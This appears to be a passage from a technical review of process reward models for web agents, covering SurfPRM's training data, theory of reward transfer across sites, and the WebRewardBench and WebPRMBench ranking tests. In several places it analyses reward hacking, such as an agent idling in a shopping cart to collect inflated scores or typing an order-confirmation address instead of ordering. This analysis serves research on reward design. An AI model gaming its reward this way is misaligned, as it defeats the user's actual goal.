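*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) supplies such missing information with a separate model that predicts the page each candidate action would lead to. The reward model takes these predictions as input. It is trained on the same collection of pairs but outputs only its answer, without a written argument. It was more accurate than an otherwise identical model without the predictions.

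### SurfPRM: building harder wrong actions

Like WebArbiter, SurfPRM writes a comparison of actions that ends in a verdict. To train it, Peng, Wang and colleagues (*From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences*, 2026) started from the same human demonstrations as WebArbiter, but took the wrong actions from a graph of the elements on each website instead of asking language models for them.

Each node in the graph is an element that a user can operate, such as a button or a link. An element's number can change when the page reloads, so the software identifies it by its role, its text and its position on the page. The graph has two kinds of edge. A spatial edge joins an element to the one that contains it, such as an option to its drop-down menu. A temporal edge joins two elements that a demonstrator used one after the other.

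Six rules use the graph to pick a wrong action for each human action. Spatial rules pick an element that someone could mistake for the right one. Temporal rules pick an action from the wrong point in the task, and spatiotemporal rules pick one that leads off the route to the goal.

| Kind | Rule | Example of a wrong action | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Nearby element | Choosing 25 February instead of 28 January in JetBlue's booking calendar | 223 |
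| Spatial | Similar text, but distant in the graph | Opening the 1984 film of *Dune* instead of the 2021 one on Rotten Tomatoes | 5,022 |
| Temporal | Repeating an earlier action | Hovering over an artist's profile again on SoundCloud | 166 |
| Temporal | Acting too early | Submitting a search on Amazon before typing any keywords | 304 |
| Spatiotemporal | Moving away from the goal | Clicking on a promotion instead of submitting the search on Micro Center | 4,020 |
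| Spatiotemporal | Going round in a circle | Clicking on the home logo on IMDb while it is showing search suggestions | 86 |

Two of the six rules supply 92% of the pairs, so the model gets little practice with mistakes of timing.

The rule about similar text requires a distance of more than four links, because a closer element may be a valid step on the same route. But the graph has 116,182 elements and only 8,271 links, or about one link for every 14 elements. Most elements therefore have no recorded path to one another, so they count as far apart. A working button on a shop's site may be chosen as a wrong action because no demonstrator used it. Peng and colleagues say the graph is only a source of plausible alternatives, not proof that an unrecorded path is impossible.

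A teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then compares the human action with the proposed wrong one and argues for the one it thinks is better. It gets up to five tries, and the researchers discard the pair only if it picks the supposedly wrong action every time. Otherwise they keep the first argument that favors the human action and train SurfPRM to reproduce it. There is no reinforcement learning stage. Checking 10,000 pairs and writing the arguments cost about $335.

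### Shortcuts in the training pairs

Many of WebArbiter's preference pairs are too easy. Peng and colleagues counted the pairs in which both actions use a real element on the page and are of the same type, such as two clicks. Only 24.19% of WebArbiter's pairs met both conditions, compared with 74.60% of SurfPRM's.

Suppose the right action is to click on element 1582, the chair shop's "Add to Cart" button, and the wrong one is to click on element 9999, which doesn't exist. A model can pick the right action by checking which number is on the page, without reading the instruction. In other pairs, the right action is a sensible click and the wrong one tries to type into something that isn't a text box. A model that has learned to spot such errors may be no better at choosing between two chairs that are both on the page.

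The agent's thoughts may provide another shortcut. In Kim and colleagues' data, one model wrote the thoughts for all the human actions and was given the result of each action. The models that proposed the rejected actions presumably did not have the results. A reward model could learn to recognise the first model's style or hindsight. Peng and colleagues warn about differences in style and confidence, and remove the candidates' thoughts from their data.

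A candidate's thought can mislead a reward model even when the action is wrong, as in a failure that Zhang and colleagues report. The task was to set a GitLab status, and one candidate's thought correctly described using the "Set status" option. But its action was to click element 6780 instead of element 6678, which was the option. WebArbiter included "correct element reference" in its criteria, rated this candidate as meeting it, and chose the action.

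SurfPRM's data also contain a shortcut. Scrolling, going back and sending the user an answer can appear as right actions, but the rules never generate them as wrong ones. In about one pair in six, the model can therefore choose the scroll or the answer without looking at the page. A model that learned this shortcut might favour an agent that answers too soon. The data also contain no wrong actions on missing elements, so SurfPRM is not trained to reject these actions, although real agents do propose them.

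### Valid actions with the wrong label

Peng and colleagues also checked 100 pairs from each dataset by hand. The action labeled wrong was actually a valid way to proceed in 30 of WebArbiter's pairs and 12 of SurfPRM's. With samples of this size, the true shares could plausibly be from 22% to 40% for WebArbiter and from 7% to 20% for SurfPRM, so SurfPRM probably does have a lower share of mislabeled pairs.

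The teacher had caught few of these cases, rejecting only 179 of SurfPRM's 10,000 pairs (1.8%). If the audit is representative, nearly 1,200 of the remaining 9,821 pairs still have a valid action labelled as wrong.

The test for discarding a pair was very lenient, because the teacher had to pick the "wrong" action five times in a row. If two actions were equally good and the teacher chose at random, this would happen only once in 32 attempts. Discarding every pair on which the teacher's first answer differed from the label would have removed 472 pairs, still well below 12%. The teacher also judged which action was better, whereas the auditors looked for alternatives that would also work. If an alternative works but takes three extra clicks, the teacher will usually be right to agree with the label.

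Some of these labels are correct as comparisons. The clearly harmful ones are those where the two actions are equally good or the alternative is better than the human's choice. Suppose the annotator ticked "black" first and the alternative was to tick "free delivery" first. In WebArbiter's reinforcement learning stage, a sensible argument for "free delivery" would receive a reward of −1. Over many such pairs, the model would learn the annotators' habits. Letting labellers mark ties, as Christiano and colleagues did, would be a simple remedy, but someone would have to look at both actions.

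### How much do better-matched pairs help?

To test the effect of well-matched pairs, Peng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on four datasets of about 10,000 pairs each. They measured best-of-five accuracy and pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model picks the better action. The test steps came from WebArena, AssistantBench and WorkArena, none of which supplied training data. The published averages weight the three benchmarks equally. The last column is calculated from the published percentages, with every step weighted equally.

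| Share of well-matched training pairs | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-five accuracy | Best-of-five accuracy, equal weight per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on pairs | 72.5% | 37.3% | 33.4% |
| 24% (WebArbiter's data) | 74.2% | 43.5% | 44.7% |
| 40% | 75.5% | 39.0% | 43.8% |
| 60% | 77.9% | 44.5% | 47.4% |
| 75% (SurfPRM's data) | 80.7% | 51.3% | 49.0% |

Pairwise accuracy rises steadily with the share of well-matched pairs, but best-of-five accuracy dips at 40%. The dip looks like an artifact of the averaging, which gives AssistantBench, with 30 test steps, the same weight as WorkArena, with 212. At 40%, the model got 8 of AssistantBench's 30 steps right instead of 12, which accounts for nearly the whole dip.

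The same problem affects the gains. Between 60% and 75%, nearly all of the improvement in both published averages comes from AssistantBench, where the number of correct steps rose from 11 to 17. On WebArena, the models trained on WebArbiter's and SurfPRM's data each got 111 of 201 steps right. On WorkArena, the number rose from 75 to 89 of 212. Better-matched pairs seem to help, but less than it looks from the averages, and not on every site.

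Other results make the benefit of SurfPRM's data more credible. Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison with five more Qwen models, and SurfPRM's data gave higher average pairwise accuracy each time, by 1.8 to 3.8 points. They also split the 3-billion-parameter model's test pairs by type. When both candidates were real elements with the same action type, best-of-five accuracy was 45.9% without training, 66.7% with WebArbiter's data and 71.5% with SurfPRM's. On the other pairs, accuracy levelled off at about 51% with either dataset. These comparisons use 10,000 of WebArbiter's pairs without its reinforcement learning stage, so they test the data rather than the finished WebArbiter model.

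A high share of well-matched pairs is not enough by itself. Peng and colleagues built another dataset in which 75.6% of pairs were well matched, but they took the wrong actions from single pages without using the graph. The model trained on it averaged 75.5% accuracy on pairs and 42.0% on best-of-five, compared with 80.7% and 51.3% for SurfPRM. They conclude that the graph supplies information that a single page cannot. But AssistantBench again accounts for most of the gap, and on *WebArena* the model trained without the graph had the higher best-of-five accuracy, at 59.7% against 55.2%. When every step has equal weight, the graph's advantage in best-of-five accuracy shrinks from 9.3 points to 2.5.

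Training on one kind of rule at a time gave average best-of-five accuracies of 49.4% for spatial rules, 43.4% for spatiotemporal rules and 35.0% for temporal rules. Training on all three together gave 51.3%. Peng and colleagues take this to mean that all three are necessary. But the full dataset was nearly twice as large as the spatial one and about 20 times as large as the temporal one, which had only 470 pairs. The temporal model made extra passes through its data to even out the amount of training, but it still saw far fewer distinct examples.

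## What theory says about carrying a learned reward to a new site

Better preference pairs make a reward model more accurate, but even a perfect set leaves part of the reward undetermined. This gap can be harmless when the model ranks actions on its training sites, but it can cause errors when a developer adds up the model's scores or uses the model on another site.

### Scores from different pages have no common scale

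In the web datasets, both candidates in a pair start from the same page, with the same instruction and history. Call all of that s, and call the candidates a and b. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding a number c(s) that depends on the page but not on the action leaves this difference unchanged:

[r(s, a) + c(s)] − [r(s, b) + c(s)] = r(s, a) − r(s, b)

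The scores r(s, a) and r(s, a) + c(s) therefore fit any number of pairs equally well. On the chair shop's results page, the model could score the filter 12.0 instead of 2.0 and the sponsored chair 10.5 instead of 0.5 without changing its predictions. If the best action in the cart scores 3.0, nobody can tell from the pairs whether the agent is better off in the cart or on the results page.

A real network's offsets aren't random, and its pretraining probably gives similar pages similar offsets. But same-page labels can't correct a wrong offset. Peng and colleagues describe absolute scores as uncalibrated across different page layouts. SurfPRM's verdicts have no offset, but they also aren't numbers that a training algorithm can add up over an attempt. Web-Shepherd's scale comes from its checklist marks, so it is only as reliable as those marks.

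### Five idle clicks in the cart

Suppose the true reward is 1 for placing the right order and 0 for everything else, and the learned score matches the true reward except on the cart page, where it adds 0.3 to every action. The learned score still ranks the actions on any single page exactly as the true reward does.

From the cart, going to the checkout earns 0.3 and placing the order earns 1, for a total of 1.3. Clicking five times on a blank part of the cart page earns 1.5 without buying anything. With no limit on the agent's actions, the best policy under the learned score is to stay in the cart forever.

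Discounting helps only if it is severe. Idling forever is worth 0.3 ÷ (1 − γ), while finishing at once is worth 0.3 + γ, so idling is worth more whenever γ is above 0.7. At γ = 0.99, idling is worth 30 and finishing at once is worth 1.29. But at γ = 0.7, the order at the end of the eleven-action purchase is worth only 3% of its full value at the start, which is too little to guide the early steps.

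Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, analyse an offset that is the same everywhere. In their example, an agent crosses a grid and receives a reward of −1 for each step, so the best policy takes the shortest route to the goal. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, and the best policy now avoids the goal. Yet comparisons of total reward between clips of equal length do not change. If every attempt has to last the same number of steps, a constant offset does not affect which policy is best, which may be one reason researchers often fix the length. Fixing the length would not help in the cart, because the agent could still choose how many of its steps to take there.

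Page offsets don't change which candidate best-of-n selection picks, because every candidate in the cart gets the same extra 0.3. They can affect tree search if it compares an action in the cart with one on the results page, because the offset may lead the search back to the cart. They can also affect training on summed step scores, for the same reason as with the idle clicks.

A training algorithm can avoid the problem by sampling several actions on one page, subtracting their average score, and crediting each action only with its own score. Ignoring later scores is equivalent to setting γ to 0. Knox and colleagues point out that single-step comparisons of immediate reward contain no information about γ. The developer therefore has to choose it, and in this example whether the agent buys the chair depends on that choice.

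### Putting pages on one scale

One remedy is potential-based shaping, which rewards only the change in score from page to page. With a discount factor of γ = 1, an idle click earns nothing, and a wrong offset can't change the best policy. It requires a score for each page rather than each action, and the agent still needs a separate reward for completing the order.

Comparing whole attempts also helps. A labeller will prefer a direct purchase to five idle clicks and no order, but the learned reward totals 1.3 for the purchase and 1.5 for the clicks. Training on this comparison would therefore reduce the offset.

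*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) establishes the most that such comparisons can reveal about a reward. The result assumes a finite set of states, unlimited comparisons of all possible attempts, and labellers whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to discounted total reward. These comparisons determine the reward except for potential-based shaping, with the same potential in every starting state, and the values of steps that no attempt can reach. Neither changes what an optimal agent does on that site. The practical drawback is that labellers have to judge long attempts and the model has to infer which steps mattered.

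A developer can also anchor the scores to states of known value. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) added imaginary steps after the end of a task, all worth 0. In 30 small grid worlds, this moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. For a web agent, the known value could come from checking the finished order.

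Even single-step comparisons could determine the reward's scale if one of the options were to do nothing. Skalse and colleagues show that, if doing nothing has a reward of 0, the rate at which people prefer an action to it determines the action's reward. For example, people would prefer an action with a reward of 0.3 in 57% of comparisons.

That calculation depends on labellers making mistakes at a predictable rate. The labels in the web datasets always favour the demonstrated action, so they provide no such rate to measure. If the labels never conflict, training can keep reducing the loss by widening the gap between two scores, so the size of the gap means little.

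Knox and colleagues' 2022 paper gives an example of why the size of a reward matters. An agent can take a safe option worth 0, or a gamble that wins a prize half the time and loses 10 otherwise. Someone who compares only outcomes ranks the prize first, the safe option second and the loss last, whether the prize is 11 or 9. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11. The chair agent faces a similar choice when it considers a cheap, non-refundable chair whose page doesn't clearly state the colour.

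### What a label for the better next action measures

Most steps in a purchase earn no immediate reward. For example, ticking the "free delivery" filter and clicking on a sponsored chair both earn 0, but a sensible labeller prefers the filter because it makes a later reward more likely.

The optimal advantage expresses this. It is the value of an action, Q\*(s, a), minus V\*(s), the expected total reward from state s under the best policy:

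A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

An action's advantage is 0 if it is a best action and negative otherwise. Suppose the best policy buys the right chair 90% of the time from the results page, but only 70% of the time after opening the sponsored chair, because the detour uses up some of its limited actions. If ticking the filter is a best action, its advantage is 0, while the advantage of opening the sponsored chair is −0.2.

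Knox and colleagues define the regret of a clip as the negative sum of its advantages, and propose that people tend to prefer the clip with less regret. In the grid where each step has a reward of −1, two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2. Their regrets are 0 and 4 respectively, which fits because most people would prefer the steps towards the goal.

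In one test, crowd workers compared clips from a delivery game. Regret predicted their choices better than the reward within each clip did, and the rewards learned with the regret model led to better policies. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also considers a model based on the change in expected return over a clip, which likewise fits human preferences better than the reward within the clip does.

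A delivery game is quite different from web navigation, and the regret model assumes that labellers can recognise a good decision, which is less likely in an unfamiliar task. But for the web datasets, the argument depends little on the experiment, because their preferred actions come from people who were trying to finish a task. The labels therefore reflect long-run value almost by construction.

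### Using an advantage as a reward

If labels reflect advantage, scores fitted to them estimate advantage, not reward. Knox and colleagues (2023) show that mistaking these scores for a reward is often harmless. With exact advantages, the best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less. A sequence of actions therefore totals 0 if every action is the best one and less than 0 otherwise, so an agent that maximises the sum acts optimally, whatever the discount factor γ.

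In the cart, with γ = 0.99, the best policy has a value of 0.99 because the order comes one step later. An idle click delays the order by another step and lowers the value to 0.9801, so the click's advantage is about −0.01. Five idle clicks would lose about 0.05 instead of earning 1.5.

But same-page pairs do not force the highest score on each page to be 0. If the learned advantage is 0.3 too high in the cart, each idle click earns 0.29 and the trap returns. More generally, if any loop (a sequence of actions that ends where it began) has a positive total reward, an agent with no discounting and no step limit does best by repeating it forever. The agent will always try to end the task if every loop has a negative total, even when it should continue.

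Knox and colleagues compared summing the learned scores with taking the highest-scoring action, in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds with computer-generated preferences. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the sign of the best loop's total score correctly predicted which method would do better. The trap is therefore real but was uncommon in these tests, although websites contain many more possible loops.

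Subtracting the highest score in each state removed the difference between the methods in all 90 grid worlds. Knox and colleagues still advise against doing this routinely, because it can change the goal if the labels reflect immediate reward. For web agents, the developer would also be limited to subtracting the highest score among the sampled candidates, so the least bad of five bad actions would score 0, the same as a correct one. When labels reflect advantage, taking the highest-scoring action is simpler and avoids the problem, which is a good argument for best-of-n selection.

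### When the same click leads somewhere else

Best-of-n selection can still fail on a new site. Suppose "Buy now" on the training shop opens a review page, where the agent can choose the colour before paying. Clicking it is a best action, with an advantage of 0. On a new shop, the same button charges the saved card and orders the chair in white, the default. If the best policy there succeeds 90% of the time by choosing black first, clicking "Buy now" straight away has an advantage of −0.9. A reward model that has learned the first shop's advantages will still rank that click at the top.

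The true reward, 1 for the right order, is the same on both shops. What differs is the dynamics, meaning the rules that determine which state follows each action. If T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to, and each action has only one possible result, then

A\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV\*(T(s, a)) − V\*(s)

A model that learns the left-hand side, the advantage, learns r mixed with T and V\* from the training site. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the advantage a "heavily entangled" reward for this reason. Even potential-based shaping can fail on a new site if the model has memorised a bonus for each click based on where that click led on the old site, instead of computing the bonus from the state the agent actually reaches.

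Fu and colleagues studied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. They proved that a learned reward works under any dynamics if four conditions hold:

- The true reward depends only on the current state.
- The learned reward also depends only on the current state.
- The learned reward reproduces the expert's optimal policy on the training environment. This policy is entropy-regularised, which means that it includes some randomness and favours better actions.
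- Every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them.

The learned reward then equals the true reward plus a constant. Conversely, if the true reward depends only on the state, any learned reward that works under all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

A link to the home page on every page would roughly satisfy the last condition, ignoring hidden state such as the contents of the cart. The leftover constant is more of a problem for web agents. It is harmless in the endless tasks that the theorem covers, but a shopping task ends when the order is placed, so a positive constant again rewards the agent for delaying.

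Experiments on simulated movement support the theory. Fu and colleagues trained a reward in a maze with an opening on the left side of a wall, then moved the opening to the right. Only their state-only reward consistently led new agents to the goal. They also disabled two legs of a four-legged robot. An agent trained on the transferred state-only reward scored 130, well below the 316 for one trained on the true reward but far above the −59 for a policy copied from the intact robot.

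For web agents, this result favours judging the state an agent reaches over judging the click that led to it. A confirmation page that lists a black chair with free delivery is good evidence of success on any shopping site. But the steps sometimes matter too, for example if the user has asked the agent not to create an account. Irreversible actions also need to be rated before the agent takes them, so a reward model that judges states has to predict the next page, either implicitly or with a separate model as in *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*.

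### What the training site cannot reveal

Skalse and colleagues prove a more pessimistic result about transfer. It covers any training data that can be calculated from Q\*, including advantages and therefore labels based on regret. Suppose a new environment has the same states and actions as the original but different dynamics. For any combination of expected rewards assigned to the actions whose outcome probabilities differ, some reward function gives exactly those values in the new environment and still fits the training data perfectly.

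For example, the "Buy now" button on the training shop never places an order immediately. No label constrains the reward for an immediate order, so that reward could be 1, −1 or 1,000.

The theorem assumes that the reward can depend on the state an action leads to. If it can depend only on the current state and the action, this freedom disappears, though shaping can still cause the errors that Fu and colleagues describe. The theorem also concerns what is possible rather than what is likely, and a language model that has read about many shops may well recognise a one-click purchase from the text around the button. Skalse and colleagues note that when two environments share few reachable states, the learned reward depends mostly on the algorithm's tendencies. The theory therefore can't predict how accurate a web reward model will be on a new site, but it identifies errors that more labels of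 the same kind would not correct.

Knox and colleagues proved in 2022 that preferences based on regret identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, but only in the environment where people compared the clips. The proof also assumes unlimited comparisons of all possible clips and a correct model of the labeller.

### How much do more sites help?

Most theorems about learning from several environments concern demonstrations, but they are relevant to preferences too. If labels follow the regret model, the odds that a labeller prefers a to b on the same page are exp(A\*(s, a) − A\*(s, b)). An expert who chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(A\*) picks a over b with the same odds. Unlimited same-page comparisons therefore give the same information as watching such an expert without limit.

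Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a slightly different model of a noisy expert that leaves the same ambiguity. They prove that a reward learned in one environment transfers to others with sufficiently similar dynamics. A reward learned in two sufficiently different environments transfers to any dynamics, with an error of at most

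ε = ε̂ ÷ [ησ sin²(θ/2)]

Here ε̂ is how far the experts fall short of optimal under the learned reward, and η and σ are constants of the problem. The angle θ measures how much the two environments differ. Dividing by the sine term multiplies the error by 4 at 60 degrees and by about 132 at 10 degrees.

In a simple two-state example, the true reward is 1 for being in state 1. In both training environments, the agent's actions have almost no effect on where it goes next, so the experts' behaviour fits the opposite reward nearly as well as the true one. In a new environment where the agent can choose to stay in state 1, an agent trained on the reversed reward learns to leave. Similarly, training on two shops that use the same checkout software might reveal little more about the reward than training on one. Additional sites help when their differences reveal why the expert made each choice.

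The theorem requires strong assumptions: a finite set of states, experts with the same true reward, and a minimum probability of visiting every state under every policy. A shop with thousands of products doesn't meet the last requirement. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also acknowledge that the constants tend to make the bound large.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) bound the learner's error in a new environment without requiring every policy to visit every state. They assume finite environments, a known level of randomness in the expert's choices, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The learner chooses where to ask for each demonstration. One part of the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other is a bias that more demonstrations in the same environments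 cannot reduce, because it comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but affect no choice in the training ones. For example, if delivery is free at every training shop, more data from those shops would not show how much delivery costs matter.

The tests used small random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations, drawn from one or more of ten training environments. The table gives each learner's worst loss across 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly different" sets, the training environments all differ from one another about equally, while in the "unevenly different" sets, some are similar to each other and others are unlike the rest.

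| Where the demonstrations came from | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| One environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| All ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| All ten in turn at first, then the most informative | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| The most informative from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |

Using all ten environments removed most of the error when they differed evenly, and choosing among them added little. The choice mattered much more when they differed unevenly. Websites probably resemble the uneven case, with many similar shops and a few unusual sites, so collecting the same number of labels from every site may be wasteful.

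In another test with 100 mazes, the method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert that can't reach a goal moves at random, which shows that no reachable square is worth more than another. Labels from dead-end pages might similarly help expose a reward model that wrongly gives a bonus for staying in the cart, though nobody seems to have tried this with web agents.

### Conditions for transfer

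None of these theorems applies directly to a language model reading a live website. Together with the way the models are trained, they suggest five conditions for a reward model to transfer:

- **The training pairs cover the features that decide the new case.** If a feature never affects a training label, its weight is a guess, and Villin and colleagues show that more data of the same kind won't improve it. A model trained only on shops with a free-delivery filter may fail on a shop that mentions delivery charges in small print.

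- **Those features mean the same thing on the new site.** A score for an action includes assumptions about what happens next. A "Buy now" button that skips the review page breaks this condition, even if it looks the same as before.

- **The labels follow one standard of success.** A single score can't fit two conflicting standards, so training produces a compromise between them. This happens if some labellers accept a chair in the cart as a purchase while others require an order. It can also happen if some judge the decision and others judge how it turned out. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, and that training or the labelling interface can influence which they choose.

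- **The page representation keeps what matters.** The model has to give the same score to two situations that look identical in its input. Websites have hidden state, whereas most of the theorems assume that the learner knows the state. A price that appears only in an image breaks this condition for a model that reads only the accessibility tree.

- **The policy stays close to the kind of behaviour that people or models labelled.** Labels do not constrain the scores of actions that never appear in the pairs. An agent might find such an action by itself, for example by typing the address of an order-confirmation page instead of ordering. Training makes this more likely, because it pushes the agent towards whatever scores highest.

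## Ranking tests on websites the model was not trained on

Theory can't predict how accurate a reward model will be on a new site, so researchers measure it. The easiest way is a ranking test, which doesn't require running an agent in a browser. The model takes a recorded page, the instruction and the steps so far as input, and ranks several candidate actions, one of which is right.

The two main ranking tests for web agents, WebRewardBench (2025) and WebPRMBench (2026), give very different results for Web-Shepherd. Its larger version, Web-Shepherd-8B, ranked the right action first at about 95% of *WebArena* steps in one test and 44% in the other.

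### How the same mistakes give different scores

Each step in both tests has one right action and four wrong ones. On the chair shop's results page, the right action might be ticking "free delivery", and the wrong ones might be clicking the sponsored chair, the home logo, a newsletter link and a filter for desks.

Pairwise accuracy counts each step's four comparisons separately, while best-of-five accuracy counts a step as correct only if the right action beats all four alternatives. Suppose a model judges ten steps, or 40 pairs, and gets eight pairs wrong. Its pairwise accuracy is 80%. If the eight errors all fall on two steps, its best-of-five accuracy is also 80%, but if they fall on eight different steps, it is 20%.

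Pairwise accuracy and best-of-five accuracy can rank models differently. On WebPRMBench, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a lower average pairwise accuracy than the older GPT-4o (82.1% against 83.7%) but a higher best-of-five accuracy (65.5% against 60.3%). Best-of-five accuracy is closer to what an agent needs when it picks one action from several. It also separates models better, since Zhang and colleagues found that best-of-five scores varied between models 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as pairwise scores.

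Trajectory accuracy is even stricter, because it requires the right choice at every step of a task. If its errors were independent, a model with 70% best-of-five accuracy would get every step of a nine-step task right only 4% of the time (0.7⁹). Trajectory accuracy differs from a success rate because the test supplies the correct history at each step, even if the model has just chosen wrongly. A real agent has to continue from wherever its mistake leads, though it can sometimes recover.

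### WebRewardBench

Kim and colleagues built WebRewardBench from 776 steps in 220 tasks. They took 707 steps from *Mind2Web*'s recorded demonstrations and recorded the other 69 themselves on *WebArena*'s sites. They generated candidate wrong actions with GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, then used rules and their own judgement to remove those that might also work.

The table shows Web-Shepherd-8B's results, first with the test's reference checklists and then with checklists the model generated. The numbers of tasks and steps in each group are inferred from the published percentages.

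| Group | Tasks | Steps | Best-of-five, reference checklist | Trajectory, reference checklist | Best-of-five, own checklist | Trajectory, own checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind2Web*, new tasks | 40 | 142 | 82.4% | 57.5% | 80.3% | 50.0% |
| *Mind2Web*, new sites | 39 | 148 | 80.4% | 51.3% | 76.4% | 38.5% |
| *Mind2Web*, new kinds of site | 121 | 417 | 85.9% | 61.2% | 76.7% | 43.8% |
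| *WebArena* | 20 | 69 | 95.7% | 85.0% | 94.2% | 80.0% |

Kim and colleagues emphasise their result of 85% trajectory accuracy on *WebArena*, which is 17 tasks out of 20. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. The tasks are also short, averaging about three and a half steps. With the same accuracy per step, a nine-step task would be free of errors about 67% of the time.

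Reference checklists are another advantage that a model wouldn't have on a new site. When Web-Shepherd-8B wrote its own checklists instead, it got only one fewer *WebArena* task right, but its trajectory accuracy on *Mind2Web*'s new kinds of site fell by 17 points.

Kim and colleagues contrast the 85% with 5% for a prompted GPT-4o-mini, but that model had no checklist. With the reference checklists, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each reached 15%. Even 15% may understate how well they can judge actions. Without a checklist, GPT-4o-mini ranked the right action first at only 5.8% of *WebArena* steps, far below the 20% expected from random scores. It rated each action separately from 1 to 5, so many candidates probably tied, and the test presumably counted ties as errors. Web-Shepherd's finer scores avoid most ties.

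### Bradley–Terry against written feedback

On WebRewardBench, Kim and colleagues also found that the Bradley–Terry version of their model was less accurate than the version that writes feedback, especially on *WebArena*.

The lack of a common scale across pages can't explain this, because ranking the actions on a single page doesn't need one. The two versions use different losses, and only one writes an assessment before it scores the action. In another experiment, removing the written feedback while keeping the checklist also reduced accuracy substantially. The comparison is therefore better evidence for writing an assessment than against the Bradley–Terry loss. Its result on unseen sites is based on 69 steps.

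### Were the new sites really new?

Web-Shepherd-8B did about as well on *Mind2Web*'s new sites as on its familiar ones, and with reference checklists it did best on new kinds of site. This is unexpected because *From Imitation to Discrimination* (2026), which trains a web agent on *Mind2Web*, describes new kinds of site as the hardest of the three groups.

One possible reason is that some of these sites were not new to Web-Shepherd, but Kim and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about where the training sites came from. According to the main text, they came from *Mind2Web*'s whole pool, which would include the test sites, but according to the appendix, they came from *Mind2Web*'s training dataset, which would exclude them. Peng and colleagues' examples of training sites include SoundCloud and Rotten Tomatoes, which also appear in WebPRMBench, whose *Mind2Web* part seems to consist of the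 same 707 steps. This overlap doesn't prove a leak, because the "new tasks" group uses familiar sites by design and the published list doesn't show which group each site belongs to.

If the appendix is right, the test sites were new, but the test data was made in much the same way as the training data. Both use human demonstrations, thoughts that a language model wrote afterwards, and wrong actions from overlapping sets of models. A reward model could learn patterns from this process that hold on every *Mind2Web* site but nowhere else. Peng and colleagues leave *Mind2Web* out of their tests because it overlaps with the training distribution. Results on other benchmarks are therefore better evidence of transfer.

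### WebPRMBench

WebPRMBench, by Zhang and colleagues, has 1,150 steps and 4,600 preference pairs. It keeps the *Mind2Web* steps, enlarges the *WebArena* part, and adds AssistantBench and WorkArena. Outside *Mind2Web*, the correct actions come from AI agents' attempts that the experts in *AgentRewardBench* had judged successful. Annotators selected the attempts with the fewest steps and removed any remaining detours. The incorrect actions come from ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reviewers discarded any that might be valid.

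The table shows best-of-five accuracy. WebArbiter-7B and Web-Shepherd-8B were trained on the same collection of human demonstrations and wrong actions, while the other models were only prompted.

| Model | *Mind2Web* (707 steps) | *WebArena* (201) | AssistantBench (30) | WorkArena (212) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-Shepherd-8B | 73.7% | 43.9% | 30.0% | 25.5% |
| WebArbiter-7B | 89.5% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 70.2% |
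| GPT-5, prompted | 62.4% | 71.6% | 63.3% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 52.6% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 39.2% | 42.8% | 53.3% | 35.8% |

WebArbiter-7B loses about 20 points on WebArena and WorkArena but remains far more accurate than its base model, Qwen2.5-7B. Web-Shepherd-8B loses 30 points on WebArena and 48 on WorkArena. Its WorkArena scores, 25.5% best-of-five and 54.6% pairwise, are not far above the 20% and 50% that random scoring would give. The 3-billion-parameter version of Web-Shepherd is practically at chance, with 21.2% and 50.0%.

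Zhang and colleagues report that WebArbiter-7B beats GPT-5 by 9.1 points on average. Of those points, 6.8 come from *Mind2Web*, which is similar to the model's training data and counts for a quarter of the average. On the 443 steps from the other benchmarks, with each step weighted equally, WebArbiter-7B scores about 70% and GPT-5 about 68%. A later WebArbiter built on Qwen3-8B has a higher average than WebArbiter-7B, 76.7% against 74.6%, but is less accurate on *WebArena* and WorkArena.

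The 443 steps also cover few websites. Apart from AssistantBench's 30 steps, the evidence for transfer comes from six sites: ServiceNow for WorkArena and five others for WebArena.

### Why Web-Shepherd's scores differ so much

Both tests appear to contain the same *Mind2Web* steps. With its own checklists, Web-Shepherd-8B ranked the right action first at 77% of these steps in Kim and colleagues' test and 74% in Zhang and colleagues'. The similar scores suggest that Zhang and colleagues ran the model properly, at least on these pages. On *WebArena*, however, its score fell from 94% in Kim and colleagues' test to 44% in Zhang and colleagues'.

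The new *WebArena* steps don't seem to be harder in general. GPT-4o scored 54% on the old ones, with reference checklists, and 67% on the new ones. Part of that rise could come from the format, because GPT-4o rated single actions in the first test and compared two in the second. But the same change made little difference on *Mind2Web*, where GPT-4o scored 50% in the first test and 53% in the second.

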